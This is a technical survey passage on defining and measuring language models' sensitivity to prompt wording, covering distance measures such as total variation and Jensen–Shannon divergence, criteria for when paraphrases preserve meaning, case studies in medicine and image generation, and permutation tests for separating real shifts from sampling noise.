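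No set of answers can gain or lose more probability than the total variation, so if the total variation is at most $\delta$ on every item, the expected score changes by at most $\delta$. A stable expected score doesn't imply a small total variation, because gains on some items can cancel losses on others. The most likely answer is guaranteed to stay the most likely only if it leads the runner-up by more than $2\delta$, since it could lose $\delta$ while the runner-up gains $\delta$. Similarly, if a rewording can change each of two models' scores by up to 3 points, a model that leads by 10 points will stay ahead, but one that leads by 4 points may not.

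A common alternative is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with their average $m = \frac{1}{2}(p + q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a p(a) \log_2 \frac{p(a)}{m(a)} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_a q(a) \log_2 \frac{q(a)}{m(a)}$$

It also runs from 0 to 1. To interpret the two measures, suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two prompts, runs the model once and shows you only the answer. If you guess as well as possible, you identify the prompt correctly with probability $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that the answer gives you about the prompt.

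The two measures can rank two changes differently, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives more weight to changes in rare answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.69 to 0.50, or from 0.99 to 0.80, the total variation is 0.19 in both cases. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.027 for the first change and 0.083 for the second, in which "no" goes from rare to fairly common. Rauba and colleagues chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it is symmetric, bounded, and sensitive to the shape of a distribution as well as its location. They apply it to similarity scores for pairs of responses instead of to the probabilities of the answers.

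For more than two prompts, the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the individual distributions. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the possible answers. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) define sensitivity as the first term alone, scaled to a maximum of 1. A model that answered "yes" or "no" with equal probability under every wording would get the maximum sensitivity, although the wording had no effect on it. Subtracting the second term gives the correct value, 0. The problem hardly affects their own experiments, which they ran at temperature 0, where the second term is close to 0, but with sampled answers their formula would count randomness as sensitivity.

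Both distances are defined over a list of possible answers, so for free text researchers must first group responses by meaning. Suppose a model replies "Yes." 90% of the time and "No." 10% of the time under one prompt, and "Yes, it is." and "No, it isn't." just as often under another. The total variation between the two distributions is 1 before grouping and 0 after. Merging answers can never increase the total variation, so very coarse groups can make any model look robust. A group for all responses that recommend radiation therapy, for example, would hide a change in the recommended dose. Choosing the groups is therefore part of choosing the target. Researchers also have to estimate these distances from a limited number of responses, and two samples from the same distribution will differ somewhat by chance.

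### A small shift and a large one

Consider a model that can only answer "yes" or "no", and two rewordings that each lower the probability of "yes".

| | From 0.51 to 0.49 | From 0.99 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0003 | 0.083 |
| Likeliest answer | Changes to "no" | Stays "yes" |
| Probability of "no" | 49% to 51% | 1% to 20% |
| Two responses to the original prompt disagree | 49.98% | 1.98% |
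| One response to each prompt disagrees with the other | 50.02% | 20.6% |

Comparing greedy answers would show a failure for the first rewording but not for the second. That is the right result for software that always acts on the greedy answer. But if 1,000 people each get a sampled answer, about 20 more of them get a "no" after the first rewording and about 190 more after the second. Comparing one sampled response per prompt couldn't reveal the effect of the first rewording, because the two responses disagree about half the time whether or not the prompt changes.

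Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *MetaLogic* when testing programs that draw images from text. They drew one image for each of two equivalent prompts and counted a failure if the images showed different things. They realized that even a perfect program would seem to fail half the time on "There is a cat or a dog" and "There is a dog or a cat", because either animal is correct. They therefore rewrote such prompts so that only one combination of objects was correct.

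This accounts for legitimate choices but not for random mistakes. Shen and colleagues report mismatches in 59% of pairs for Flux.dev and 71% for DALL-E 3, and some of these would probably have occurred even if both images had been generated from the same prompt.

### Average or worst case

Freiesleben and Grote's formula has to hold for all changes in the domain, so a single bad variant violates it, however rare. They contrast this with measures of uncertainty, which weight each possibility by its probability.

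*ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) builds such weights into its definition of robustness, which is the probability that a random small change to the prompt leaves the output distribution unchanged. In one test, the researchers added typos to a prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 347 of 400 altered versions passed their statistical test. A worst-case definition would call the generator not robust to these typos, while theirs puts its robustness at about 87%. The statistical test checks only whether the images match the original prompt less well. If the prompt asked only for a dog, a typo could change every dog from a poodle to a terrier and still pass.

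The best summary depends on who will write the prompts. *State of What Art?* (2024) recommends the average over many instructions for developers who release a general-purpose model, because its users will phrase their prompts differently. A company that builds one fixed instruction into a product can look for the best one, as long as it confirms the choice on new data. The worst case matters when someone may deliberately search for a weak spot, or when a single failure would be very serious. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) estimates the whole distribution of scores over 100 or more templates, which provides intermediate summaries such as the score that 95% of the templates exceed.

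Worst-case results are hard to compare between studies because testing more wordings can only lower the worst score. That score also depends partly on chance. If 20 wordings all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests each on its own set of 100 questions, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 72% on average.

It also matters whether "worst" means the worst wording for a whole benchmark or for each question. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) varies the wording of individual queries instead of an instruction they all share. If a model answers only question A correctly with one wording and only question B with another, each wording scores 50% on the two questions. But a user who picks the worse wording for each question gets 0%.

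The worst-case approach also has a logical limit. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2025) considers the requirement that a model behave the same on any two sufficiently similar inputs. A model might answer "yes" to one prompt and "no" to another, with the two connected by a chain of prompts in which each is similar to the next. The answer must then change somewhere along the chain, so two similar prompts get different answers. If such chains connect all inputs, only a model that gives the same answer to every input can meet the requirement.

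Near-synonyms easily form chains like this. "Is the film good?" is close to "Is the film decent?", which is close to "Is the film passable?", and a few more steps lead to "Is the film poor?" Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing each variant with the original question instead of with its neighbour. Allowing a small change in probability at each step also helps. If the probability of "yes" may shift by 0.02 per step, it can fall from 0.99 to 0.01 in 49 steps without breaking the rule. Hornischer likewise considers a probabilistic notion of robustness the most promising solution.

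### What robustness is not

Robustness is easy to confuse with three other properties. Accuracy means giving correct answers. Consistency means giving responses that agree with each other, whether or not they are correct. Low randomness means giving nearly the same text each time the model receives the same prompt. If the target is the distribution over answers and the tolerance is 0.05, the model in each made-up case below has one of these four properties and lacks the other three.

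| Property | Behaviour under two wordings of the same question |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Asked whether 91 is prime, the model answers "yes" half the time under both wordings. |
| Accuracy | Asked for a prime number below 20, it gives 2 or 3 under one wording and 17 or 19 under the other. |
| Consistency | Asked whether 91 is prime, it writes a new explanation each time and wrongly concludes "yes" in 98% of responses under one wording and 85% under the other. |
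| Low randomness | Asked for 7 × 8, it always gives 54 under one wording and always 58 under the other. |

Real models also show these combinations. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. The version that changed its answers least often when the question was reworded got only 40.0% of answers right on PadChest, a set of chest X-rays unlike those in its training data, while another version got 82.1%. The more stable version had probably memorized patterns in the questions, and ignoring the X-ray removes one possible cause of changed answers. In Errica and colleagues' experiments, adding an example of each class to the prompt cut Mixtral's sensitivity on one dataset from 0.203 to 0.017, but its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell slightly from 0.672 to 0.652.

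A very random system can also be robust to its prompt. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to produce random values that follow a distribution stated in the prompt. The paper compares 1,000 responses to each of several versions of a prompt, including one that begins with an irrelevant remark about the weather. In the larger models, the version used made almost no difference to how closely the responses followed the requested distribution.

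Some definitions combine robustness with accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as the ability to preserve correct behaviour under small changes to the input, so a model that is always wrong cannot be robust. This definition suits someone who wants a single figure for choosing a model. But a low figure doesn't show whether the model reacts to the wording or doesn't know the answer, and these problems need different solutions. Changes in accuracy can't replace a separate measure of sensitivity either because, as *POSIX* (2024) points out, they can't distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a new wrong answer to every variant. A separate measure also needs no list of correct answers.

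### Robust systems and robust findings

Philosophers of science apply the word "robust" to findings, whereas engineers usually apply it to a particular system. The ecologist Richard Levins argued that if several models with different simplifications lead to the same result, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) describes a practice in which scientists vary the features of a model, such as a simulation of an ecosystem, and check which of its results remain.

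In a study that uses a language model, the model's outputs can be robust without the study's finding being robust, and vice versa. Suppose a researcher has a model rate the tone of newspaper articles and finds that newspaper A is more negative than newspaper B. Under a second prompt, 15% of the articles get a different rating, but A is still more negative. The ratings aren't robust, but the finding is, at least across these two prompts. Conversely, the model might give each article the same rating under all 50 prompts a researcher tries, while a different model and a group of human readers find no difference between the newspapers.

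Levins's argument depends on the methods being independent. The philosopher William Wimsatt warned of *illusory robustness*, in which several methods agree because they share an unnoticed flaw. One language model's answers to fifty paraphrases all reflect the same training data and any bias the model has about newspaper A, so their agreement adds little evidence. Using a different model adds more, as does using a different method, such as human readers. Houkes and colleagues similarly argue that results from scientific models have a stronger claim to independence when they survive a change of the whole modelling technique than when they survive a change of settings.

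A finding that holds under all 50 prompts may still be false if none of them gets the language model to measure tone properly. Houkes and colleagues discuss a well-known model of segregation, in which people on a checkerboard prefer to have some neighbours from their own group. A result that holds for every setting of that model is likewise true of real cities only if one of those settings describes them correctly.

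A finding that fails such a test can still be informative. If newspaper A looks more negative only when the prompt counts criticism of the government as negative, the researcher has learned that the newspapers differ in how much they criticize the government.

### Image generators

The definitions also work for image generators, which return a random picture for each prompt. *Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave et al., 2025) used six of them to generate portraits of hospital staff, with 100 images per prompt, and sorted the people in the images into men and women. This gives each prompt a distribution over two answers. FLUX.1-dev generated a man in 5% of images when the prompt asked for a "beautiful" portrait of a surgeon, and in 67% when it asked for a "corporate" one. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.62, far more than chance could explain with 100 images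 each, and the most likely answer changes from a woman to a man.

Qwen-Image drew every surgeon as a man under all five wordings in the study, so it is perfectly robust by this measure even though it always followed the stereotype.

Whether FLUX.1-dev counts as robust depends on the set of prompt variants. "Corporate" and "beautiful" describe different styles, so the prompts are not paraphrases, and nobody would expect the pictures to look the same. But neither word specifies the surgeon's gender, and a user might reasonably expect a change of style not to affect it.

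## Which rewordings should leave the answer unchanged?

Every definition of robustness in the previous section depends on which rewordings are included in the set $V$ of prompt variants. If $V$ includes a rewording that changes the question, a model that answers the new question correctly will look fragile, but if $V$ contains only trivial edits, almost any model will look robust. Choosing $V$ is the hardest part of the definition because whether two requests ask for the same thing depends on what the answer is for.

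| Case | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in a sum | "What is 17 + 25?" | "Waht is 17 + 25?" |
| Medical register | "I have had chest pain since this morning. Should I see a doctor?" | "My chest's been killing me since this morning and I'm freaking out. Do I need a doctor?" |
| Leading survey question | "Should the city close its centre to cars?" | "Don't you agree that the city should finally close its centre to cars?" |

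The answer to the sum should be the same for both wordings. The two medical messages could come from the same patient on the same morning, but the second suggests stronger pain or more anxiety. The reworded survey question makes it obvious which answer the asker hopes for.

### What a wording reveals

Language models react to a prompt's style because people don't choose their style at random. Kunievsky and Evans (2025) point out in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* that small changes in tone or word choice often go with differences in the writer's personality or mood, even when the request is the same. A model that learns to predict human text learns these associations too. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments that a prompt both specifies a task and influences which task the model infers.

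This causes trouble for researchers who use models to simulate people. According to *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), changing one variable in a prompt can also change unstated variables that the researcher meant to hold constant. Suppose a researcher raises the price of a cola from $2 to $6 and asks whether a simulated customer would buy it. The model may infer that the customer is in a stadium instead of a supermarket, so its answer reflects the change in location as well as the change in price.

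Some inferences of this kind are useful; for example, a model should probably explain fractions differently to someone who writes like a child. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore proposes that models use personal information selectively and ignore features that have no causal bearing on the right answer. Someone still has to decide which features those are for each question, since a patient's sex matters for abdominal pain but not for a sprained wrist.

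Models also change their answers in response to text that carries no relevant evidence. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) found that even minimal, theoretically uninformative context changed the results in every model tested. So a changed answer doesn't show that the model drew a sensible inference from the wording.

### Criteria for preserving meaning

Researchers use several criteria to decide whether two prompts are equivalent, and the criteria disagree about the cases above.

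| Criterion | Typo in a sum | Medical register | Leading survey question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gold answer | Equivalent | Equivalent if the answer key ignores tone | Doesn't apply, as no answer is correct |
| Same user intent | Equivalent | Probably equivalent | Doubtful, as the asker may want agreement |
| Human judgement | Equivalent | Raters may disagree | Most raters would notice the pressure |
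| Similar embeddings | Probably equivalent | Depends on the cut-off | Probably equivalent, as most words are the same |
| Same construct | Equivalent, unless the test is about spelling | Equivalent for a test of medical knowledge | Not equivalent |

A *gold answer* is the correct answer according to a benchmark's key. Comparing gold answers works for the typo, but it would also accept "What is 6 × 7?" as a rewording of "What is 17 + 25?" because both have the same gold answer. A paraphrase can also make a question harder without changing its answer. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) asked models whether mathematical statements were true. GPT-4o made about twice as many errors when a definition replaced a term (such as "has exactly two positive divisors" for "prime") as when the rewording was superficial. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) attributes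 changes in accuracy after paraphrasing to the model, but that is justified only if the paraphrases preserve the difficulty as well as the meaning.

User intent is closer to what matters, but researchers can't observe it and have to infer it from the wording, which is what they are varying. Kunievsky and Evans propose at one point that two prompts share an intent if they reliably produce the same output distribution. Taken literally, this would make every model consistent by definition, and in their experiments they use a separate check instead.

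Human judges make mistakes and disagree. Thomas and Thomas audited 15 paraphrases in which GPT-4o had changed a logical connective, and seven of them had changed the meaning. A typical error turned a one-way statement into a two-way one. A number that divides both $m$ and $n$ also divides $m + n$, but the reverse is false, because 2 divides 3 + 5 but divides neither 3 nor 5, so models that rejected the two-way paraphrase were right. Even on material this precise, agreement between two annotators was only 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

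*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tests models with small linguistic changes to existing questions, and avoids having to judge whether each altered question is equivalent to the original. For the classification tasks, four annotators chose the right label for each altered text without knowing the original's label. If the label had changed, the item stayed in the test with its new label. If the annotators couldn't settle on a label, the researchers dropped the item. This works well when there are only a few possible labels, but would be much harder for free text.

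*Embeddings*, which Kersting and colleagues used to compare answers, are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of texts. Comparing them takes little compute, but Thomas and Thomas note that it misses errors like the one above. The leading survey question would probably pass this check too, because it shares most of its words with the original.

Whether an edit is harmless depends on the *construct*, the ability or attitude that a researcher wants to measure, so the same edit can be harmless in one test and not in another. Capital letters don't matter for a sum, but they are a legitimate clue when the task is to find names in a text, since "Battlefield 3" is a game and "battlefield" is a place. In *FLUKE*, most models did worse at finding names when the capitals changed. The leading question isn't a harmless rewording because it measures how the respondent reacts to pressure as well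 as the opinion. But neutral rewordings of survey-like questions can change the verdict too. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) gave 15 models nine versions of such questions about the ordinary meaning of words. Both possible verdicts occurred in all but nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

The construct is the best starting point because defining it requires researchers to say what the answer is for. They can then use the other criteria to check individual rewordings, though each criterion misses some errors.

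### Doctors as a standard for medical questions

To judge whether a change of register should leave the answer unchanged, one can check whether experts give the same answer to both versions. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, asked ten physicians and five models whether patients could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the case descriptions in a more colourful or more anxious tone, or to swap or remove the patient's gender. GPT-4o's recommendations matched the physicians' majority verdict in 91.7% of the original cases, but the agreement rate fell by 10 percentage points with the colourful tone.

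Because a rewrite might have changed the medical facts by accident, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions. The physicians' average accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. The comparison with physicians is weaker evidence than it seems, because choosing cases on which they were stable makes them look stable. The researchers also acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation doesn't prove that two descriptions are equivalent. For example, a rewrite could make a visit more urgent without changing whether the patient needs one.

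The models may also react to any change in the prompt, not to tone or gender in particular. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that an edit meant to change one thing always changes the wording in incidental ways too. On medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of a model's answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. They also reanalysed *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which had concluded that models respond more than clinicians do to gender and style. When they compared these effects with those of similarly sized paraphrases, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. This weakens the claim about gender and style, but the models still aren't robust, because a plain paraphrase can change their answers.

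Larger changes of register are harder to interpret. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patient voices, one shaped by money and work and the other by family and tradition. Twelve open models made 26% more errors with the patient voices. In one case, the clinical version has "no hallucinations" where the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models correctly ruled out a dementia that causes hallucinations when given the clinical version, but eight of 11 chose it when given the patient's.

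Three physicians found no missing or altered facts in a sample of the retellings, but the patient versions were more than twice as long, and most added details that could matter, such as a home remedy. The gap in accuracy was about the same however much relevant detail a retelling added, which suggests that these details weren't the main cause. On the strictest subset, where both patient versions stated the age as a number and added at most one relevant detail, the gap was 6.5 points instead of 9.6.

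### Models that ignore changes that matter

A model can also fail by giving the same answer when the question has changed. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that neural networks are too sensitive to irrelevant changes and also too insensitive to many relevant ones. Reducing one failure can increase the other. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) found that image classifiers trained to resist small changes were worse at detecting small changes that altered the image's correct label.

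Language models fail in the same way when a familiar problem contains an unfamiliar condition. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) pairs simple school problems with versions that differ in one small but crucial condition. On the changed versions, leading models of early 2025 often recited the usual solution, and their accuracy often fell by more than 60%. In Otmakhova and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, adding a negation changed whether the answer was right in 15% of cases for GPT-4o and 7% for the newer GPT-5. Spelling changes did so in 1% of cases for both models.

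A score that measures only sensitivity to paraphrases rewards this failure. Thomas and Thomas take the theorems that a model judges correctly in their original form and count how many it gets wrong in at least one paraphrase. Of the 43 theorems that every model initially got right, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 41.9% wrong in at least one paraphrase, and DeepSeek V3 got 4.7% wrong. Since all the theorems are true, a program that always prints "TRUE" would score 0%, the best possible result.

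A test of paraphrases also needs some edits that should change the answer, because a program that always prints "TRUE" would otherwise get a perfect score on true theorems. To rule out this explanation for the models' results, the researchers wrote a false version of each of 50 theorems by making one subtle edit, such as dropping a condition. On a balanced mix of true and false statements, the program gets 50%, while Claude Haiku got 89.3%. Haiku answered every wording correctly for 82% of the false statements and 50% of the true ones.

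### Splitting variance into intent, phrasing and residual uncertainty

Kunievsky and Evans combine both requirements in one measure. Let $I$ be the user's intent, $p$ a prompt that expresses it, and $v$ a number taken from the model's response. The total variance of $v$ splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_I\big(E[v \mid I]\big)}_{\text{intent}} + \underbrace{E_I\big[\mathrm{Var}_{p \mid I}(E[v \mid p])\big]}_{\text{phrasing}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p)\big]}_{\text{residual}}$$

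Suppose we ask a model how many trucks to hire, using two wordings. The average answers are 2 and 4 trucks for 150 boxes, and 8 and 10 trucks for 500 boxes. Repeated answers to any one prompt have a variance of 1. The two intents, 150 boxes and 500 boxes, have averages of 3 and 9. Each is 3 away from the overall average of 6, so intent contributes $3^2 = 9$ to the variance. Within each intent, each wording's average is 1 away from the intent's average, so phrasing contributes $1^2 = 1$. With the residual variance of 1, the total is 11, of which intent accounts for 82%, phrasing 9% and the residual 9%.

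A good model should have a large intent share, because 500 boxes need more trucks than 150, and a small phrasing share, because the number of trucks needed doesn't depend on how someone asks. A model that averaged 3 trucks regardless of the wording or the number of boxes would have no variance from phrasing, but also none from intent. The residual combines sampling noise with uncertainty about the task. A large residual is bad for an arithmetic problem but acceptable for a question that people could reasonably answer under different assumptions.

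The experiment used 15 everyday tasks from five domains, such as estimating a travel time or a tax bill. Each task had three intents, created by changing one value such as the income. For each task, GPT-4o-mini translated the question through two other languages and back into English 500 times and checked that the meaning was the same. The researchers kept the 50 most diverse versions and collected 50 responses at temperature 1 for each version and value, or 7,500 responses per task and model. Averaging their results over the 15 tasks gives these shares:

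| Model | Intent | Phrasing | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8% | 5% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 5% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 8% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% | 6% | 61% |

Larger models respond more to intent, but phrasing accounts for no smaller a share of the variance in their answers. These are averages, and the results differ widely between tasks. In the 70B model, intent accounted for 95% of the variance on a question about how long a supply of prednisone would last, but 0.1% on one about the travel time to Sydney from various cities.

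On the truck question, phrasing accounted for 5% of the variance in the 8B model's answers and intent for only 2%, compared with 2% and 81% for the 70B model. Kunievsky and Evans conclude that the 8B model is hardly sensitive to the number of boxes. But its total variance was 3,410 (a standard deviation of 58 trucks), against 2.4 for the 70B model. Phrasing thus accounted for a variance of about 170 in the 8B model's answers and about 0.05 in the 70B model's. The 8B model's answers were so erratic that both shares would look small even if phrasing and intent had sizeable effects, so researchers should report the total variance along with the shares.

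The phrasing share may also include changes of meaning, because choosing the most diverse of 500 paraphrases favours any that drifted from the original and that the check missed. As with other Sobol indices, uncorrected sampling noise would also inflate the phrasing share, here by up to two percentage points. The intent share is a Sobol index too, so it depends on the values the researchers chose. It also ignores direction, so a model that recommended fewer trucks for more boxes could get the same share as one that recommended more.

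For answers that aren't numbers, Kunievsky and Evans use entropy instead of variance. The part due to phrasing is then the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answer distributions for different wordings of the same intent, averaged over the intents.

### Prompts that leave requirements out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt *underspecified* if it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. One of its examples is a travel assistant whose instructions don't mention visas. Itineraries with and without a visa reminder both comply with the prompt, but a traveller without a visa may be turned away at the border.

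One study collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and tested prompts that each stated only some of them. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They met unstated requirements about format much more often than conditional ones, such as warning about bad weather. How often they met an unstated requirement also depended on the rest of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts that averaged 8.9 percentage points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. Stating every requirement isn't a reliable remedy, because accuracy fell by as much as 19% as the list grew.

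Some reported sensitivity may therefore come from vague prompts. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the possible labels. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts fell from 14.4 points to 0.6. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the labels on a news classification task, the fuller prompts gave lower accuracy and more variation. The study covered only Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters.

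Variation among acceptable answers can alert a prompt's author to an ambiguity, but an ambiguous prompt can also produce stable answers. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, asked coding models to write the same program repeatedly. One task was to find the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. The models' programs always returned the largest number of any kind, but the hidden tests required the largest whole number. On MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, models settled on a single wrong interpretation in over 10% of the original tasks and over half of some deliberately underspecified versions.

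"Wrong" here means different from what the tests require, and in the example the models' reading was just as reasonable. More samples wouldn't have helped much. If 29 programs in a row behave the same way, one can be 95% confident that any other behaviour has a probability of at most 10%, but one still wouldn't know which behaviour the user wanted.

### Paraphrases written by a language model

Most large studies use language models to write their rewordings, and the quality varies. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 paraphrases from each of three models. The share that kept the meaning was 96% for GPT-OSS 20B, 78% for Qwen3 4B and 62% for Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the three.

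Having the same model write the variants and take the test also risks circularity. Otmakhova and colleagues used GPT-4o for both. They compared how often human checkers accepted its edits of each type with how robust it was to that type, and found no clear relation. GPT-4o wrote dialect well but was sensitive to it. It struggled to add compound words to a text but handled them well when reading. So skill at writing a type of edit doesn't guarantee robustness to it. The study doesn't show whether GPT-4o handles its own paraphrases better than another model's, which would require variants from several writers.

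There is a plausible reason why model-written paraphrases might be easier. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when three models rewrote personal stories, the new versions were between 4.5% and 22.6% less surprising to GPT-2, an older language model. Text that is more typical of what models expect could be easier for them to process. The evidence from benchmarks is mixed:

| Source | Questions | Effect of model-written paraphrases on accuracy |
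|---|---|---|
| *MMAU-Pro* (2025) | About audio recordings | Up to 5 points higher |
| *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) | School science | 6 to 10 points lower |
| *Say It Another Way* (2025) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Less than 2.5 points in either direction |

This may be because models saw the original wording of old, public benchmarks during training and lose that advantage on reworded questions. On newer questions, the paraphrases' more predictable language may matter more. None of these results separates the two effects, so a fall in accuracy could understate a model's sensitivity to wording if the paraphrases also made the questions easier.

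Models can also help find bad paraphrases. Thomas and Thomas flag a paraphrase if most models fail it after answering the original correctly. In MathCheck, a mathematics benchmark, this method flagged 4 of 129 groups of questions, and removing the faulty paraphrases moved GPT-4o from second to fourth among the four models they compared. But the method would also flag a correct paraphrase that exposes a weakness shared by most models. Someone has to read the flagged items before deleting them, or some of the failures the test was supposed to find will be removed too.

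## How can a real shift be told apart from chance?

When two prompts ask the same question, a model may answer them differently by chance. If it says "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, two runs on the same prompt disagree in 42% of cases. If rewording the question reversed these proportions, so that the model said "yes" only 30% of the time, one response to the original and one to the reworded version would disagree in 58% of cases. Disagreement is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely after this large shift as after none.

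Researchers who sample only one response per prompt count random variation as an effect of the wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this mistake to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in experimental psychology, in which researchers treat something they sampled at random as if it were fixed.

### A permutation test on twenty answers

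Suppose the researcher collects ten answers to each version and gets eight "yes" answers with the original wording and three with the new one. A *permutation test* measures how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. If the wording had no effect, all 20 answers would come from the same distribution, and every way of splitting them between the two prompts would be equally likely. So the researcher pools the 11 "yes" and nine "no" answers and considers all 184,756 ways to split them into two groups of ten. Of these, 12,892 produce a gap of at least five. That share, 0.07, is the *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two output distributions are identical.

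Researchers conventionally call a difference *statistically significant* if the p-value is below 0.05, so this difference is not significant. But that doesn't show that the model is robust, because a test with only ten answers per prompt can easily miss a large difference. If the true rates were 80% and 30%, as observed here, the test would find a significant difference in only 43% of such experiments. This percentage is called the test's *power*.

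### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Counting works for "yes" and "no" but not for free text, where almost every response is different. Rauba and colleagues extend the permutation test to free text with a method they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. It has four steps:

1. Draw $k$ responses to the original prompt and $k$ to the altered one.
2. Turn each response into an embedding and compute similarities between pairs of responses. One set, $P_0$, holds the similarities between responses to the original prompt. The other, $P_1$, holds the similarities between each response to the original prompt and each response to the altered one.
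3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $P_0$ and $P_1$. The result, $\omega$, is the effect size.
4. Pool all $2k$ responses, split them at random into two groups of $k$, and repeat steps 2 and 3. After $B$ random splits, of which $c$ gave an $\omega$ at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(1 + c)/(1 + B)$.

With ten responses per prompt, $P_0$ contains 45 similarities and $P_1$ contains 100. If altering the prompt makes no difference, a response to the altered prompt should be about as similar to a response to the original as two responses to the original are to each other.

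Step 4 shuffles the responses instead of the similarities because the similarities depend on each other. For instance, one odd response lowers every similarity that involves it. Shuffling also reuses the responses from step 1, which avoids generating more of them, usually the step that takes the most computation.

In their first case study, Rauba and colleagues gave nine models a healthcare question and placed "Act as" and a role in front of it. They expected the four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, to leave the answers alone, and the other four (comedian, robot from the future, child, and reviewer for the NeurIPS conference) to change them. Counting the significant results in their table gives:

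| Models | Medical roles | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Seven smaller models | 7 of 28 | 6 of 28 |

They conclude that smaller models are less robust. The smaller models do look worse as a group, but their individual results are mixed. Llama-3.1-8B reacted to three of the other roles and none of the medical ones, the same count as GPT-3.5. Gemma-2-9B reacted to three medical roles and none of the others. Phi-3-mini had no significant result for any role, which could mean that the roles don't affect its answers or that its answers vary too much for the test to find a shift.

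The effect sizes are also easy to misread. For GPT-4, $\omega$ was 0.32 for the comedian (p < 0.001) and a nonsignificant 0.22 for the doctor. The 0.22 doesn't mean that 22% of the outputs changed. $\omega$ is usually above zero even when the prompt has no effect, because two finite samples tend to differ somewhat by chance.

In the second case study, models gave advice on heart disease for made-up patients. Some edits to the prompt, such as a new name for the patient, should not have changed the advice, while others, such as a cholesterol value that moved the patient into a different risk group, should have. The researchers counted how often the test detected a change after each kind of edit. For the edits that mattered, Phi-3 had the highest detection rate when they allowed false alarms in 1% of cases, and Mistral-7B had the highest when they allowed 5%. This is a better test of robustness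 than the first case study, because a model whose advice never changed would do badly.

In the third case study, Rauba and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed the model. Only SmolLM and Llama-3.1 gave responses significantly different from GPT-4's, which they summarize as most models aligning with GPT-4. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show alignment, just as eight "yes" answers against three don't show robustness. They don't report how many responses they drew, so a reader can't tell how large a difference the test could have missed.

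### How the method's settings affect the result

The result depends heavily on the embedding model. In the comparison of embeddings, none of the medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002, which Rauba and colleagues used for most experiments, but all eight roles did with each of three other models. The finding that medical roles change nothing is therefore not reliable. The large effects of the child and comedian roles are fairly reliable, since those two roles had the largest effects with all three alternatives.

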